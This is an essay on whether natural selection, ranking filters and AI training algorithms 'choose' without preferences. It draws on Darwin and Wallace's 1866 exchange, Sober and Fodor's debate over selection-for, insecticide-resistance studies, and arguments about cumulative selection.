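# Filters and Choosers: Whether Natural Selection and Learning Algorithms Set Priorities Without Preferences or Intentions

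## The dispute over the word "selection", and the terms needed

Natural selection is the process by which living things with useful inherited differences leave more offspring than others of their kind, so that those differences spread through the population. Charles Darwin set out the theory in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Two newer processes resemble it. Optimisation algorithms, including those that train artificial intelligence, change something step by step in whatever direction improves a score, and ranking programs sort people or documents so that only those at the top go further. People describe all three as if they wanted something, saying that evolution "favours" a longer beak, the algorithm "tries" to cut its errors, and the hiring software "prefers" graduates. Darwin's first readers were already asking him whether such verbs describe something real in the process or are merely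 shorthand.

### Wallace's letter and Darwin's answer

On 2 July 1866, Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the theory independently, wrote to Darwin asking him to change its name. He was exasperated that intelligent people kept missing the "self acting & necessary effects" of natural selection, and he cited two recent critics. An anonymous writer in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had faulted Darwin for not seeing that natural selection, like a breeder's selection, needs "the constant watching of an intelligent 'chooser'". The French philosopher Paul Janet, whose book Wallace knew from a review, had objected that the process needs thought and direction.

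Wallace blamed the term "selection" itself, Darwin's constant comparison with breeders, and the sentences in which Nature selects, prefers, or seeks "only the good of the species". The last charge was partly unfair, because Darwin never wrote in the *Origin* of nature "preferring", as the editors of his correspondence point out in a note to Wallace's letter. But he did write of natural selection "favouring the good and rejecting the bad", and a reader could understandably take that phrase to imply that someone was doing the favouring.

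Wallace proposed replacing "natural selection" with "survival of the fittest", which the philosopher Herbert Spencer had coined in 1864. He called the new phrase the plain expression of the facts and the old one a metaphor for them, and he thought nobody could suppose that the fittest need an intelligent chooser to survive. He also pointed out that Darwin used "natural selection" in two senses, for the preservation of favourable variations and for the change this preservation produces. A sorting process and its result can have quite different properties, and using one name for both makes it easy to credit one with what belongs to the other.

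Darwin's reply of 5 July 1866 was friendly but mostly unyielding. He thought Spencer's expression excellent and the point about the double sense "unanswerable". But he objected that "survival of the fittest" could not serve as "a substantive governing a verb". One can write that natural selection shaped the wing, but it is awkward to write that the survival of the fittest shaped it. Darwin noticed that Spencer himself kept using the older term. He also thought it was too late to change the name, because a new edition of the *Origin* was almost printed and naturalists at home and abroad had adopted the term. He joked that whether they would drop it must now depend "on the survival of the fittest".

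The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection* traces the objection back to 1857, when the Harvard botanist Asa Gray complained that Darwin treated natural selection as an agent. Darwin answered that he used the term much as a geologist uses "denudation", and that without it he would have to write out a long formula every time. He then gave the formula, which in modern words is that, in a severe struggle for life, any variation of the slightest use to an individual tends to survive and be inherited. He later considered "natural preservation", but feared that it would seem a truism and would lose the link with breeding.

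By 1861 so many reviewers had read a deity into the theory that Darwin added a defence to the third edition, as Gordon Chancellor recounts in *Darwin's Origin of species, third edition (1861)*. Taken literally, Darwin conceded there, natural selection is "a misnomer". Yet chemists speak of the "elective affinities" of the elements, although an acid does not elect the base with which it "will in preference combine", and astronomers speak of gravity as ruling the planets. By Nature he meant "only the aggregate action and product of many natural laws". (The preference in this passage belongs to an acid.)

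The comparison with gravity helps less than Darwin hoped. Eyes and wings look like a craftsman's work in a way that orbits do not, so readers are more tempted to take the verb literally in biology than in astronomy. Darwin had also built his case on an analogy with breeders, who do choose. His long formula for Gray is the better defence, because it mentions no chooser and can replace the name without changing any of the theory's predictions. By the same standard, any talk of choosing is harmless shorthand if someone can expand it into a description without a chooser and lose nothing. If the expansion does lose something, the word may be literally true.

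In 1859 Darwin wrote that natural selection "is daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation; from the second edition on, he wrote that one may "metaphorically" say so. He kept the sentence in which nature "cares nothing for appearances", but in 1861 he added an apology for the personification. The fifth edition, of 1869, went furthest towards Wallace's view. Darwin retitled the fourth chapter "Natural Selection; or the Survival of the Fittest" and, by the count in the editors' notes to Wallace's letter, added the phrase in seven places in that chapter's text and six elsewhere. He now called Spencer's expression "more accurate". He kept his defence of the term "natural selection", but sharpened "misnomer" to "false term" and changed the "rejection" of injurious variations to their "destruction". This last change did more than the new heading to remove the suggestion of a chooser, because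 rejection implies a judge, whereas even frost can destroy.

Some readers misread or criticized the new phrase too. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* records that in 1871 James Martineau took it to mean survival of the better, and that others have taken it to mean survival of the strongest. Chancellor, in *Darwin's Origin of species, fifth edition (1869)*, calls it a step backwards because it is a tautology, since the fittest are by definition the survivors. That is true if "fittest" means "whatever survived", but not if a naturalist first says which trait ought to help, such as thick fur in a cold valley, and then counts which animals live. Changing the phrase did not end the misunderstanding, and precise definitions are more likely to do so.

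### One hundred candidates and ten places

Suppose 100 people apply for a college course with 10 places. The college could set a fixed pass mark of 70 on a test and admit everyone who reaches it, which might happen to be ten people. It could have software rank the applicants by mark and admit the top ten. Or it could ask a tutor to read the files, imagine how each applicant would get on, and take the ten she expects to do best. All three methods may admit the same ten people, and then nobody could tell from the names alone which one the college had used.

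The bar is a *filter*, a process that lets candidates continue or stops them according to their properties, without representing what follows from the sorting. It responds to a mark and doesn't represent the course or what happens to the ten. A *ranking* orders candidates by a score, and it becomes a filter only when places are limited. If fifteen people reach 70, the bar admits all fifteen but the ranking still admits ten, because under a ranking each applicant's result depends on everyone else's mark as well as her own.

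The tutor is a *chooser*, a system that represents options and their outcomes and settles on one because of how it ranks those outcomes. A person can also act as a filter, as a clerk does when he compares each mark with 70 and stamps the form, whatever else he is thinking. The two differ in what explains the result, since the bar passed the ten because of their marks, while the tutor picked them because of what she expected of them. If the college changed the course from accountancy to nursing but kept the same test, the tutor would probably pick other people, while the bar and the list would pass the same ten until someone rewrote the test.

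*Differential continuation* is a broader notion. It means that some variants persist or multiply more than others, whether or not any variant is removed. If all 100 applicants get in, and ten of them each train three successors while the other ninety train one each, the next generation has 120 members. Thirty of them come from the original ten, whose share has risen from 10 per cent to 25 per cent without anyone being turned away. The term does not specify the cause. Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould made the same distinction in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (1986) between sorting, which describes differences in birth and death, and selection, which is one cause of them. A lottery for the ten places would also sort the applicants, but it would not be a filter, because none of their traits would affect the result. Even with a real filter, the ten who get in may share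 many traits that did not help them get in, a difficulty that the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated with a child's sorting toy.

*Optimisation* is movement towards states that score higher on some measure, whether or not anything represents that measure. One round of admissions optimises very little. But if the ten admitted each year coach the next year's hundred applicants, and the applicants turn out roughly like their coaches with some variation, the average mark will tend to rise over the years. This can happen without anyone aiming for a higher average or tracking it.

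The remaining two terms apply to choosers. A *preference* is a system's own ranking of options, which guides what it does. An *intention* is a commitment to bring about a represented result by a represented means. Theories of preference disagree about how much must underlie such a ranking, which matters for cases like the admissions software. Its output is guided by a ranking of applicants, but nothing so far shows that it ranks outcomes for itself.

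A person can have a preference and lack the matching intention. In the chapter *Selection by Man*, from his 1868 book on domesticated animals and plants, Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a predetermined standard, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they value most with no thought of altering the breed. His example in the *Origin* is a man who keeps pointers, tries to get good dogs and breeds from his best, but "has no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed". Over centuries, the preferences of successive owners change the breed, although each owner intended only to get good dogs and breed from the best.

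### How training changes a model

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it. Most of them are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a network. Engineers let an algorithm set the weights instead of writing the model's rules by hand. The algorithm goes through a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes.

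The adjustment uses a number, the *loss*, to measure how bad a mistake is. In the first stage, pre-training, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3, so confident errors produce a large loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) puts the average loss on the company's main test data at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The company has since reached losses below 0.8. Strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged along the way, although the formula for the loss does not refer to either subject. OpenAI stresses that nobody could have known in advance that those abilities would appear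 at those levels.

*Gradient descent* is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each parameter the algorithm works out the slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step the other way:

new value = old value − step size × slope

If a model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)², then at *w* = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves *w* to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. The second moves *w* to 1.08 and lowers the loss to about 3.69. *w* approaches 3, though each step uses only the slope at the current value of *w*. This process is optimisation in the sense above. It filters out no candidates, because there is only one model throughout. Whether it also counts as a kind of selection depends on how much mathematics it shares with evolution.

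A later stage, *reinforcement learning*, looks more like the hundred applicants. The model is now a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose it writes 100 answers to an algebra question and ten are right. A *grader*, which may be a person, another model or a program that checks the result, gives each answer a score called a *reward*. The training algorithm uses these scores to adjust the model's parameters so that answers like the ten become more probable and answers like the other ninety less probable. The model can still produce answers like the ninety, but they make up a smaller share of its output, which is differential continuation among behaviours.

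People can misread "reward" in the same way they misread "selection" in 1866. In the algorithm, a reward is a number that sets the direction and size of an adjustment, but the word suggests a treat that the model receives and enjoys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts "rewarding" and "penalising" in quotation marks and explains them as positive and negative feedback. A model could still come to represent its reward and care about it, but evidence for that would have to come from studying the trained model rather than from the word.

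### Whose preferences?

Saying that a selecting process "wants" something may mean that the process has preferences, that whoever designed it has them, or that its product has them. Some of these claims can be true and others false in the same case. The college's bar has no preferences, but the people who set it at 70 presumably had some, and the ten students have many that did not come from the bar.

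Darwin's critics confused these claims. Those who took natural selection for "an active power or Deity" attributed a preference to the process or to someone behind it. Others, Darwin reported in 1861, thought that the word implied conscious choice "in the animals which become modified", and one objected that natural selection could not apply to plants, because plants have no volition. Plants do lack volition, but that is a fact about the product and does not affect whether useful variations spread among them. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer from dogs' preferences that the process that produced their wolf ancestors had preferences too. A chatbot's engineers have preferences about how it should behave, and gradient descent is arithmetic, but neither fact settles whether the finished model has preferences of its own.

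## How a sieve can select for one property and not another

Elliott Sober's toy is a closed container with discs across it at several levels. The holes in the top disc are large, and those in each disc below are smaller. The balls inside come in three sizes, with the largest coloured red, the middle ones yellow and the smallest green. If a child turns the toy upside down and shakes it, all the balls collect at one end. When she turns it the right way up and shakes it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones fall to the bottom.

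The balls at the bottom are all small and all green, but they fell through only because they are small. A small ball painted red would still fall through, and a large ball would stay at the top whatever its colour. Sober, a philosopher of biology, used this toy sieve in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) to distinguish "selection of" from "selection for". There is selection *of* green balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* smallness alone.

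Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, defines "selection for" in living things. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, takes "selection of" a trait to mean that individuals with the trait have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. Fitness here is the ability to survive and reproduce.

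Hearts give a biological example. If only some animals in a population had hearts, those animals would pump blood and make a thumping noise, and the others would do neither. Philosophers call these two traits *coextensive* because exactly the same animals have both. If the animals with hearts replaced the others, there would have been selection of both pumpers and thumpers, but presumably selection only for pumping.

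### Why the phrase sounds mental

A boy can want a green ball without wanting a small one, even if every green ball in the shop is small. Similarly, there can be selection for one property without selection for another that always accompanies it. Philosophers call expressions like "wants" and "selection for" *opaque*, or *intensional* with an *s*. The most familiar examples are verbs for states of mind, such as "believes" and "intends", so people can easily suspect that anything described by such an expression must involve a mind too.

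In *Against Darwinism*, Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind at Rutgers University, gives the example of a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. The zinnias with the most elaborate roots happen to fetch the best prices. She is selecting for price and not for roots, and she may know nothing about roots. Fodor says she selects for whatever she has in mind when she selects.

But statements about which property caused something are also opaque, as Sober points out, and causation isn't a mental process. The ball fell because it was small, not because it was green, even though the small balls and the green balls are the same balls. *Intensional*, the term for opaque contexts, is easy to confuse with *intentional*, the term for states such as beliefs and desires that are about something. Fodor complained about the similar spelling but kept the two words distinct. His case against Darwin also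 rested on the question of what in the world could make it true that there was selection for one of two coextensive traits rather than the other.

### Fodor's argument

His argument has four premises:

1. To explain why organisms have the traits they have, the theory of natural selection needs the notion of selection for a trait.
2. When two traits are coextensive, which of them there was selection for depends on what would have happened if they had come apart. Only two things could settle that: the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or laws about which traits win against which.
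3. No agent does the selecting in nature.
4. There are no such laws.

Fodor concluded that natural selection can't explain the distribution of traits among living things.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Fodor illustrated with frogs that snap at flies. In a pond where nearly all the small dark moving specks are flies, a frog that snaps at specks catches as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies. The two would fare differently only in some other pond, where the specks were mostly pellets. So the difference between selection for snapping at flies and selection for snapping at specks seems to lie in what would happen in ponds that don't exist. In Granny's case, her interest in money determines what she would do if the short-rooted zinnias started selling better. Nature has no such chooser, and Fodor made fun of biologists and psychologists who write as though it did.

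Laws could also settle what would happen in imaginary ponds, since a law covers possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor objected that whether a trait helps depends too heavily on circumstances. Being green helps an animal if its background is green, unless the camouflage also hides it from mates. Being large may put off predators or make it harder to run from them. He thought there was no more reason to believe in a general rule favouring large bodies, even one with exceptions, than in a rule favouring small ones, since the world is full of both large and small creatures. He compared the search for a theory of selection with the search for a theory of getting rich. There is an explanation of how each rich person got rich, but explanations such as inheritance, fraud and luck have little in common.

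Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), and their critics disagreed with them and with one another about what it was meant to prove. Sober read them as holding that no statement of the form "there was selection for this trait but not for its constant companion" is ever true. In a reply to critics for the paperback edition, they rejected that view as preposterous. They accepted that one trait can be the cause of success and that scientists can discover which one it is. They denied only that natural selection, as Darwinians describe it, could distinguish the cause from its companion. This more modest claim is harder to refute, and it bears more directly on whether discrimination needs a mind.

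### Mechanism as a third option

Fodor was prepared to bet "moderate sums" that minds and laws were the only two options. In a footnote, he considered one other candidate, Sober's toy. He retold it with pebbles, some round and red, others square and of another colour, and a filter with round holes. He agreed that the filter sorts for shape. He also agreed that no law of selection is needed to say so, because the structure of the mechanism determines what would happen to a green round pebble.

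Sober used this point in his 2008 reply, "Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism," arguing that if the structure of a toy can determine which property matters, so can the structure of an animal's environment. In cold air, an animal with thin fur loses heat faster than one with thick fur, whatever other traits go with the fur. The second premise therefore leaves out an option that Fodor had accepted in his footnote.

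Fodor's reservation about the toy was that it would treat a single marble just as it treats a hundred, whereas competition is central to Darwinian selection. The toy does differ from selection in this way, as a fixed pass mark differs from a ranking for limited places. But the second premise still fails, because a ranked applicant also gets in on her mark and not on the colour of her ink.

Sober's 2010 paper answers another objection that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini raised to the toy. They noted that a cook sieves flour to get the smallest particles while a prospector pans for gold to get the largest, and inferred that what a sieve sorts for depends on what its user has in mind. Sober agrees that someone must say whether the aim is to reach the bottom or to stay at the top. But whichever the user picks, the holes make the result depend on size and not on colour. In nature, nobody has to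 choose what counts as success either, because the theory concerns only survival and reproduction.

Even when there is a breeder, her intentions don't guarantee which property is selected for. Suppose Granny means to keep the zinnias with the brightest petals, but her eyesight is poor and she keeps the tallest instead. Height causes a plant to survive her weeding, so in Sober's sense there is selection for height. "Selecting for" can also describe a person's aim, and Fodor's story about the market makes the two meanings look like one because Granny gets what she is after in it.

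### Fisher's sex ratios

A toy's mechanism explains only that toy, and Fodor argued that if every case of selection has its own mechanism, there is no general theory of selection, only many separate histories. Sober answers with a model that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

In Sober's simplified version, parents can produce either all sons or all daughters. Every offspring has one mother and one father, mating is random, and a son takes the same resources to raise as a daughter. Suppose the current generation has 60 males and 40 females, who together produce 120 offspring. Since each of the 120 has one father and one mother, the average male has two offspring and the average female has three. A parent who raised ten daughters can therefore expect 30 grandchildren, while a parent who raised ten sons can expect 20. There is selection for producing daughters whenever males are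 in the majority, and for producing sons whenever females are.

The result mentions no particular species or place, and it covers populations that have never existed. Unlike Fodor's imaginary rules, it also includes a condition. Daughters are better when males are in the majority. Without that condition, the claim that daughters are better than sons is no truer than its opposite. Sober thinks Fodor missed such laws because he looked for statements about traits that left out the environment.

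Biologists call such results models, and this one follows mathematically from its assumptions, so someone might object that it isn't a law because laws must be discovered empirically. Sober replies that the argument fails either way. If mathematical truths can be laws, there are laws of selection and the fourth premise is false. If they can't, then something other than a mind or a law can support claims about what would have happened, and the second premise is false.

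Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that such models trace the consequences of idealised assumptions and don't reveal what causes evolution. They also thought that real laws would be impossibly complicated, because they would need a separate variable for every kind of creature and every kind of environment, and Central Park alone has more than ten thousand species. The objection about complexity doesn't apply to Fisher's model, which needs only a few conditions and no variable for species. The objection about causes is stronger. Suppose that all the mothers who bear only daughters also have spotted coats. Fisher's reasoning attributes their success to the shortage of females, but it can't rule out that the spots also help, so a biologist would have to find out what the spots do.

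Fisher's model is therefore a reply to the charge that there can be no general theory, and the appeal to mechanism is a reply to the question about coextensive traits. Sober happily admits that little can be said about what all cases of selection for a trait have in common. He compares the theory to classical physics, which has separate laws for gravity and electrical forces but a common set of laws for what forces do once they are present.

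### When two traits never come apart

If someone drinks whisky with ice and gets tipsy, it is easy to find out whether the whisky or the ice was responsible by trying each without the other. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini regarded this test as elementary. Sober says that biologists do the same with organisms. They could stop hearts from pumping while letting them thump, or muffle the thump while letting them pump, and see which animals suffer. If two genes always occur together in the wild, researchers can disable one, then the other, then both in a laboratory.

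Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that this is beside the point, because scientists have minds and evolution doesn't. Natural selection can't run an experiment, look inside an organism or ask about anyone's intentions. On their account, it can respond only to the correlation between a trait and success, and when two traits always occur together, that correlation is the same for both.

This reply uses "distinguish" in two ways. A scientist distinguishes a cause from something that merely accompanies it by finding out which one produces the effect. A disc with holes distinguishes large balls from small ones by holding back the large ones, which involves no investigation. Natural selection works like the disc and doesn't have to infer causes from correlations. An animal whose heart fails to pump dies, whether or not anyone has established that pumping is what matters.

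Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right about the outcome, however. If a useless trait always occurs with a useful one, the two spread at exactly the same rate. Biologists have long known of such useless traits. Some arise because one gene has several effects, others because two genes lie close together on a chromosome. Unrewarded traits can spread in a similar way when engineers train a language model. A count of the survivors won't show which trait helped them survive, but the count isn't the only relevant fact.

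They also objected to the definition itself. If "there was selection for pumping" just means that pumping caused success, then the fact that pumping caused success can't explain why there was selection for it, just as being an unmarried man can't explain why John is a bachelor. Sober accepts that the two phrases mean the same and that no further mechanism could fit between them. The objection would be serious if biologists wanted to explain selection for pumping, but they usually want to explain why nearly all the animals have hearts now. That is a separate fact from what hearts did for the animals' ancestors, because a trait can cause success in one generation and still fail to spread if the young don't inherit it.

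### Insecticides

Sober's examples of well-supported claims include selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT among agricultural pests. Resistance is a good test because resistant insects differ from others in many ways, and researchers can now alter one of those differences by itself.

In *CRISPR/Cas9 modified An. gambiae carrying kdr mutation L1014F functionally validate its contribution*, Grigoraki, Cowlishaw and colleagues (2021) edited a single mutation into malaria mosquitoes. The mutation changes a nerve channel targeted by pyrethroids, the most widely used insecticides against these mosquitoes. Because the mosquitoes came from a fully susceptible strain, the researchers could confirm that the mutation itself contributes to resistance.

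Earlier work had also linked mutations of this kind to a change in how well mosquitoes carry viruses, but the strains in those comparisons differed in other genes too. Kay, Patterson and colleagues (2023), in *Knockdown resistance allele L1014F introduced by CRISPR/Cas9 is not associated with altered vector competence*, compared an ordinary laboratory strain with the same strain plus the mutation. They infected both with o'nyong nyong virus and found no significant difference in how often the virus turned up in the insects' bodies. The mutation causes insecticide resistance, but the change in how well mosquitoes carry viruses may only have accompanied it in the earlier strains.

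Neither experiment measured reproductive success in the wild, which the definition of "selection for" requires. ffrench-Constant and Bass (2017), in *Does resistance really carry a fitness cost?*, warn that laboratory strains reveal little about how much resistance reduces insects' fitness in the field. Fodor was right that the value of a trait depends on circumstances. *Insecticide Resistance Alters Oviposition Preference in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that certain variants of one gene helped fruit fly larvae survive on food containing DDT or imidacloprid but did not protect them against a third insecticide, spinosad. The circumstance here is the chemical in the food, which researchers can name and change.

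"Selection for resistance" can also misrepresent a trait's past. ffrench-Constant and Bass describe a study of pinned Australian blowflies from before 1950, when farmers began to use organophosphate insecticides. Two of the 21 flies already carried a mutation that protects against one of them, malathion. The flies had never been exposed to malathion, so protection from it can't explain why the mutation had persisted until then.

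Their case of the peach potato aphid comes even closer to Fodor's puzzle. One form of this aphid lives on tobacco and has extra copies of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down nicotine. By chance, the enzyme also breaks down neonicotinoids, synthetic insecticides that resemble nicotine. The aphids could therefore survive both chemicals long before anyone made a neonicotinoid. But only the ability to survive nicotine could have helped them at the time, because their food contained nicotine and no neonicotinoids. Once farmers started spraying neonicotinoids, the other ability could help too. In the aphids' past, the contents of tobacco leaves were enough to separate the two abilities, without a mind or an experiment.

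### When the causes cancel out

Lewens, in *The natures of selection* (2010), argues that Sober uses "selection" sometimes for variation in fitness and sometimes for selection for properties. An example from Sober's 1984 book shows how the two can differ. Suppose a population contains 100 each of two types, one more vulnerable to disease and the other to predators. Disease kills 30 of the first type and 10 of the second, and predators kill 10 of the first and 30 of the second, so 60 of each type survive.

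The two types do equally well, so no selection has taken place if selection means variation in fitness. There has still been a good deal of selection for properties, namely resistance to disease and the ability to escape predators. In the terms of the college admissions example, the two types continue at the same rate even though two filters have acted on them.

Jeler argues in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* that philosophers should define selection by what traits cause and not by overall fitness. He cites an experiment by the biologist Ulrika Candolin on water boatmen, insects whose males compete for females. Large bodies helped males compete and large foreleg segments hurt them, but large males tended to have large segments too. As a result, segment size was not correlated with mating success overall. A biologist who looked only at this net result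 would have missed both effects.

A single trait can also raise success in one way and lower it in another. ffrench-Constant and Bass report that blowflies resistant to the insecticide diazinon survived the Australian winter less well than others, until a change in a second gene removed the disadvantage. In such a case, "having the trait causes success" is true for one part of the year and false for another. Jeler addresses this by requiring only that a trait be a contributing cause, one that raises or lowers success by some route, whatever its net effect. This is sensible, but it means that knowing a trait is selected for isn't enough to predict whether it will spread.

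Lewens also questions Sober's treatment of selection and drift as distinct forces. Drift is the change in a population that comes from chance differences in births and deaths, but selection can also act against variance in the number of offspring. Suppose every member of one type leaves two young each year, while every member of another leaves one in a bad year and three in a good year, and adults live for only one year. Both types average two young, but after one bad year and one good year the steady type has multiplied by four and the variable type by three. Because the fluctuations affect which type becomes more common, it is hard to attribute them to chance and the rest to selection. These disputes are about where selection begins and ends, and none of the proposed boundaries involves a mind.

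### Flies, specks and food

Some philosophers have suggested that if selection can be for one property and not its companion, it may also explain how a state inside an animal comes to be *about* one thing and not another. According to *teleological* theories of representation, a state of a frog's brain represents whatever its function is to track, and a mechanism's function is the effect that explains why the mechanism was selected for.

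Fodor's frog is the standard difficulty for such theories. The frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing moving at the right distance and speed, so it is hard to say whether its brain state represents a fly, a dark speck, or food. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) recounts a common answer, which is to imagine these properties occurring separately. If the dark specks had been pellets, the mechanism wouldn't have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. On this reasoning, the frog represents flies. But other philosophers use the same reasoning to argue that it represents food, since a fly without nourishment would have been no use to a frog.

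Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths objected in 1995 that, by the same argument, the frog would have to represent "a fitness-enhancing thing", because flies that were no help to survival wouldn't have mattered either. So would every other animal with an evolved representation. They thought it was a mistake to choose between descriptions at different levels, like asking whether a sieve had sorted for redness or for having a colour. In their view, the frog's state can be about specks for a neuroanatomist and flies for an ecologist, and the ambiguity is harmless.

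Artiga rejects this diagnosis. Nothing can be red without having a colour, but something can be a fly without being nutritious, so the frog's candidate properties can occur separately. He also thinks that if the answer depends on which scientist is asking, it no longer explains what the frog's own state is about. He objects to the original argument on simpler grounds. Sober's distinction separates properties that caused success, like size in the toy, from properties that merely accompanied it, like colour. It can't choose among the frog's candidates because all of them were causes. Darkness and movement triggered the tongue, and nourishment kept the frog alive.

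The imagined ponds also give odd results. Suppose the useful thing about flies is a certain protein, and imagine that flies had lacked it. Whether frogs would have turned to other prey depends on whether those animals were poisonous or too fast to catch. As Artiga says, it is hard to believe that what a frog's brain state is about today depends on the speed of animals it doesn't eat.

Artiga's objection doesn't undermine the lesson of the toy, but it limits what follows from it. A process without a mind can respond to one property and not to another that always accompanies it, because this requires only a causal difference between the two. Representing something as a fly and not as a speck requires more than a causal difference, and "selection for" doesn't provide it. So the fact that a process sorts for a property is no evidence that it wants the property or has it in mind. Granny would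 grow something else if her zinnias stopped selling, but the discs would keep letting small balls through even if the balls started to jam the bottom of the toy.

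## Whether selection only removes candidates or also creates new forms

The discs in Sober's toy separate small balls from large ones but never produce a new size. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether natural selection is limited in the same way. On the *negative view*, selection removes some existing variants but has no part in producing them. On the *creative view*, it also helps produce new forms. If the creative view is right, "filter" is too weak a word for selection's role in the evolution of eyes and wings, and a reader may again suspect a designer.

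### The reading class

The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries compared natural selection to a sieve, which destroys unfit variations without picking out the best. He wrote in 1904 that selection may explain why the fittest survive, but "it cannot explain the arrival of the fittest". *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) places Sober in the same tradition and takes the example that has done most to persuade people of this view from Sober's 1984 book.

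Sober held that Darwin's theory works like the admission rule for a class that accepts only children who read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not how any of the children learned. Sam's father helped him with his first books, a teacher taught Aaron to spell, and joining the class didn't change how well either boy read. Earlier theories, such as Lamarck's, explained change in a species by change in its individual members, whereas Darwin's could explain it even if no individual ever changed.

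The negative view therefore claims both that selection works by removal and that it doesn't explain where variants come from. Someone can reject either claim and keep the other. Luque rejects the claim about removal.

### Birds on a rich island

Suppose five pairs of healthy birds reach an island with plenty of food. One pair metabolises food twice as fast as the others, which leaves it more time for breeding. Every bird finds a mate and raises young, none dies early, and food doesn't run short for many generations. Fast metabolism still becomes more common. Luque's point is that selection isn't acting as a filter here, because no bird is removed.

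He also built a simulation that starts with one blue ball and one red ball. No ball dies. In each generation, every blue ball makes two copies of itself and every red ball makes one.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue balls | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 547 |
| Red balls | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 53 |
| Blue share | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% | 91% |

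At these rates the seventh generation should have had 729 blue balls and 64 red ones, so by then the screen was running out of space. But the blue share had already reached 88 per cent while there was still space for every ball, and the number of red balls had increased at every step.

"Differential continuation" fits both the birds and the balls, because it requires only that some variants multiply more than others. Nothing stops any candidate in either case, so "filter" doesn't fit. In another version of the simulation, both colours copy themselves at the same rate, but the blue balls are too big to fit through the gaps in a wall. The blue balls stall at 57 while the red ones reach 324. The wall is a filter, although no balls die in this version either.

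Sober knew that selection does not always require one variant to lose. He compared some cases to tennis, where a point for one player is a point against the other, and some to golf, where each player's score is independent. Luque objects that the toy can illustrate only survival, not reproduction. Most real islands do fill up, and some birds then die or fail to breed. Selection can accurately be called a filter at that stage, but it began many generations earlier.

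Luque concedes that his simulation contains nothing creative. It has no mutation, so it only changes the proportions of two colours that were there from the start. It therefore doesn't answer De Vries's objection that natural selection may explain the survival of the fittest but not their arrival.

### Neander's lottery

The philosopher Karen Neander argued in 1995 that selection does more than remove candidates. She accepted that selection only sorts existing variants in a single round. But the variants that spread in one round are the starting points for the next, so selection affects which variants are likely to arise later.

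Suppose a useful trait needs two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a million. If only one animal carries the first mutation, the second is very unlikely to occur among its few young. But if the first mutation is useful by itself and spreads until a million carriers are born in every generation, the second will occur among them about once a generation. Selection has increased the number of animals in which the second mutation would complete the trait, without changing the mutation rate.

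Neander illustrated the argument with a lottery in which a ticket has to match seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, works out how much difference it makes to keep the numbers that already match. If the chance of a match at one position is *p* and there are *L* positions, the average number of attempts is:

- 1/*p*^*L* if the player redraws every number each time
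- about *L*/*p* if the player keeps each match, even when the matches have to come in a fixed order

For Neander's ticket, redrawing everything takes about 22 billion attempts on average. Keeping the matches takes about 200 attempts if they must come in a fixed order, and fewer than 80 if they can come in any order. The gap widens quickly with length. The biologist Richard Dawkins used a 23-letter phrase in a similar example. At one guess a second, a random search for it would take about 10^25 years, and a cumulative search would take about ten minutes. Even a billion individuals making a billion random guesses each could expect to find a string of only about 12 letters, by Arthur's calculation.

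The lottery example is misleading in one way, because something must compare each number with a winning ticket. If evolution needed a picture of the finished eye, it would look much more like a chooser. Arthur says that he, Dawkins and Neander do not believe evolution searches for a target, and that the example only shows how long it takes to reach an improbable result by small steps. In nature, a partial eye spreads because it helps the animals that have it now.

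The argument therefore depends on a usable route existing. Arthur compares two ways of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. Four changes are enough if the intermediate steps can be any string of letters. If every step has to be an English word, the route through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL takes five, and some pairs of words have no such route. A biologist who explains a particular organ by cumulative selection still has to show that the intermediate forms were viable.

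Luque's best evidence that such routes exist comes from bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone and fed them glucose. The flasks also contained citrate, which these bacteria could not use. Over more than 50,000 generations, all the populations became better at growing on glucose, but only one became able to live on citrate. That ability depended on several earlier mutations in a particular order. Luque credits selection with keeping each of them in the population, and he calls selection in such experiments an amplifier.

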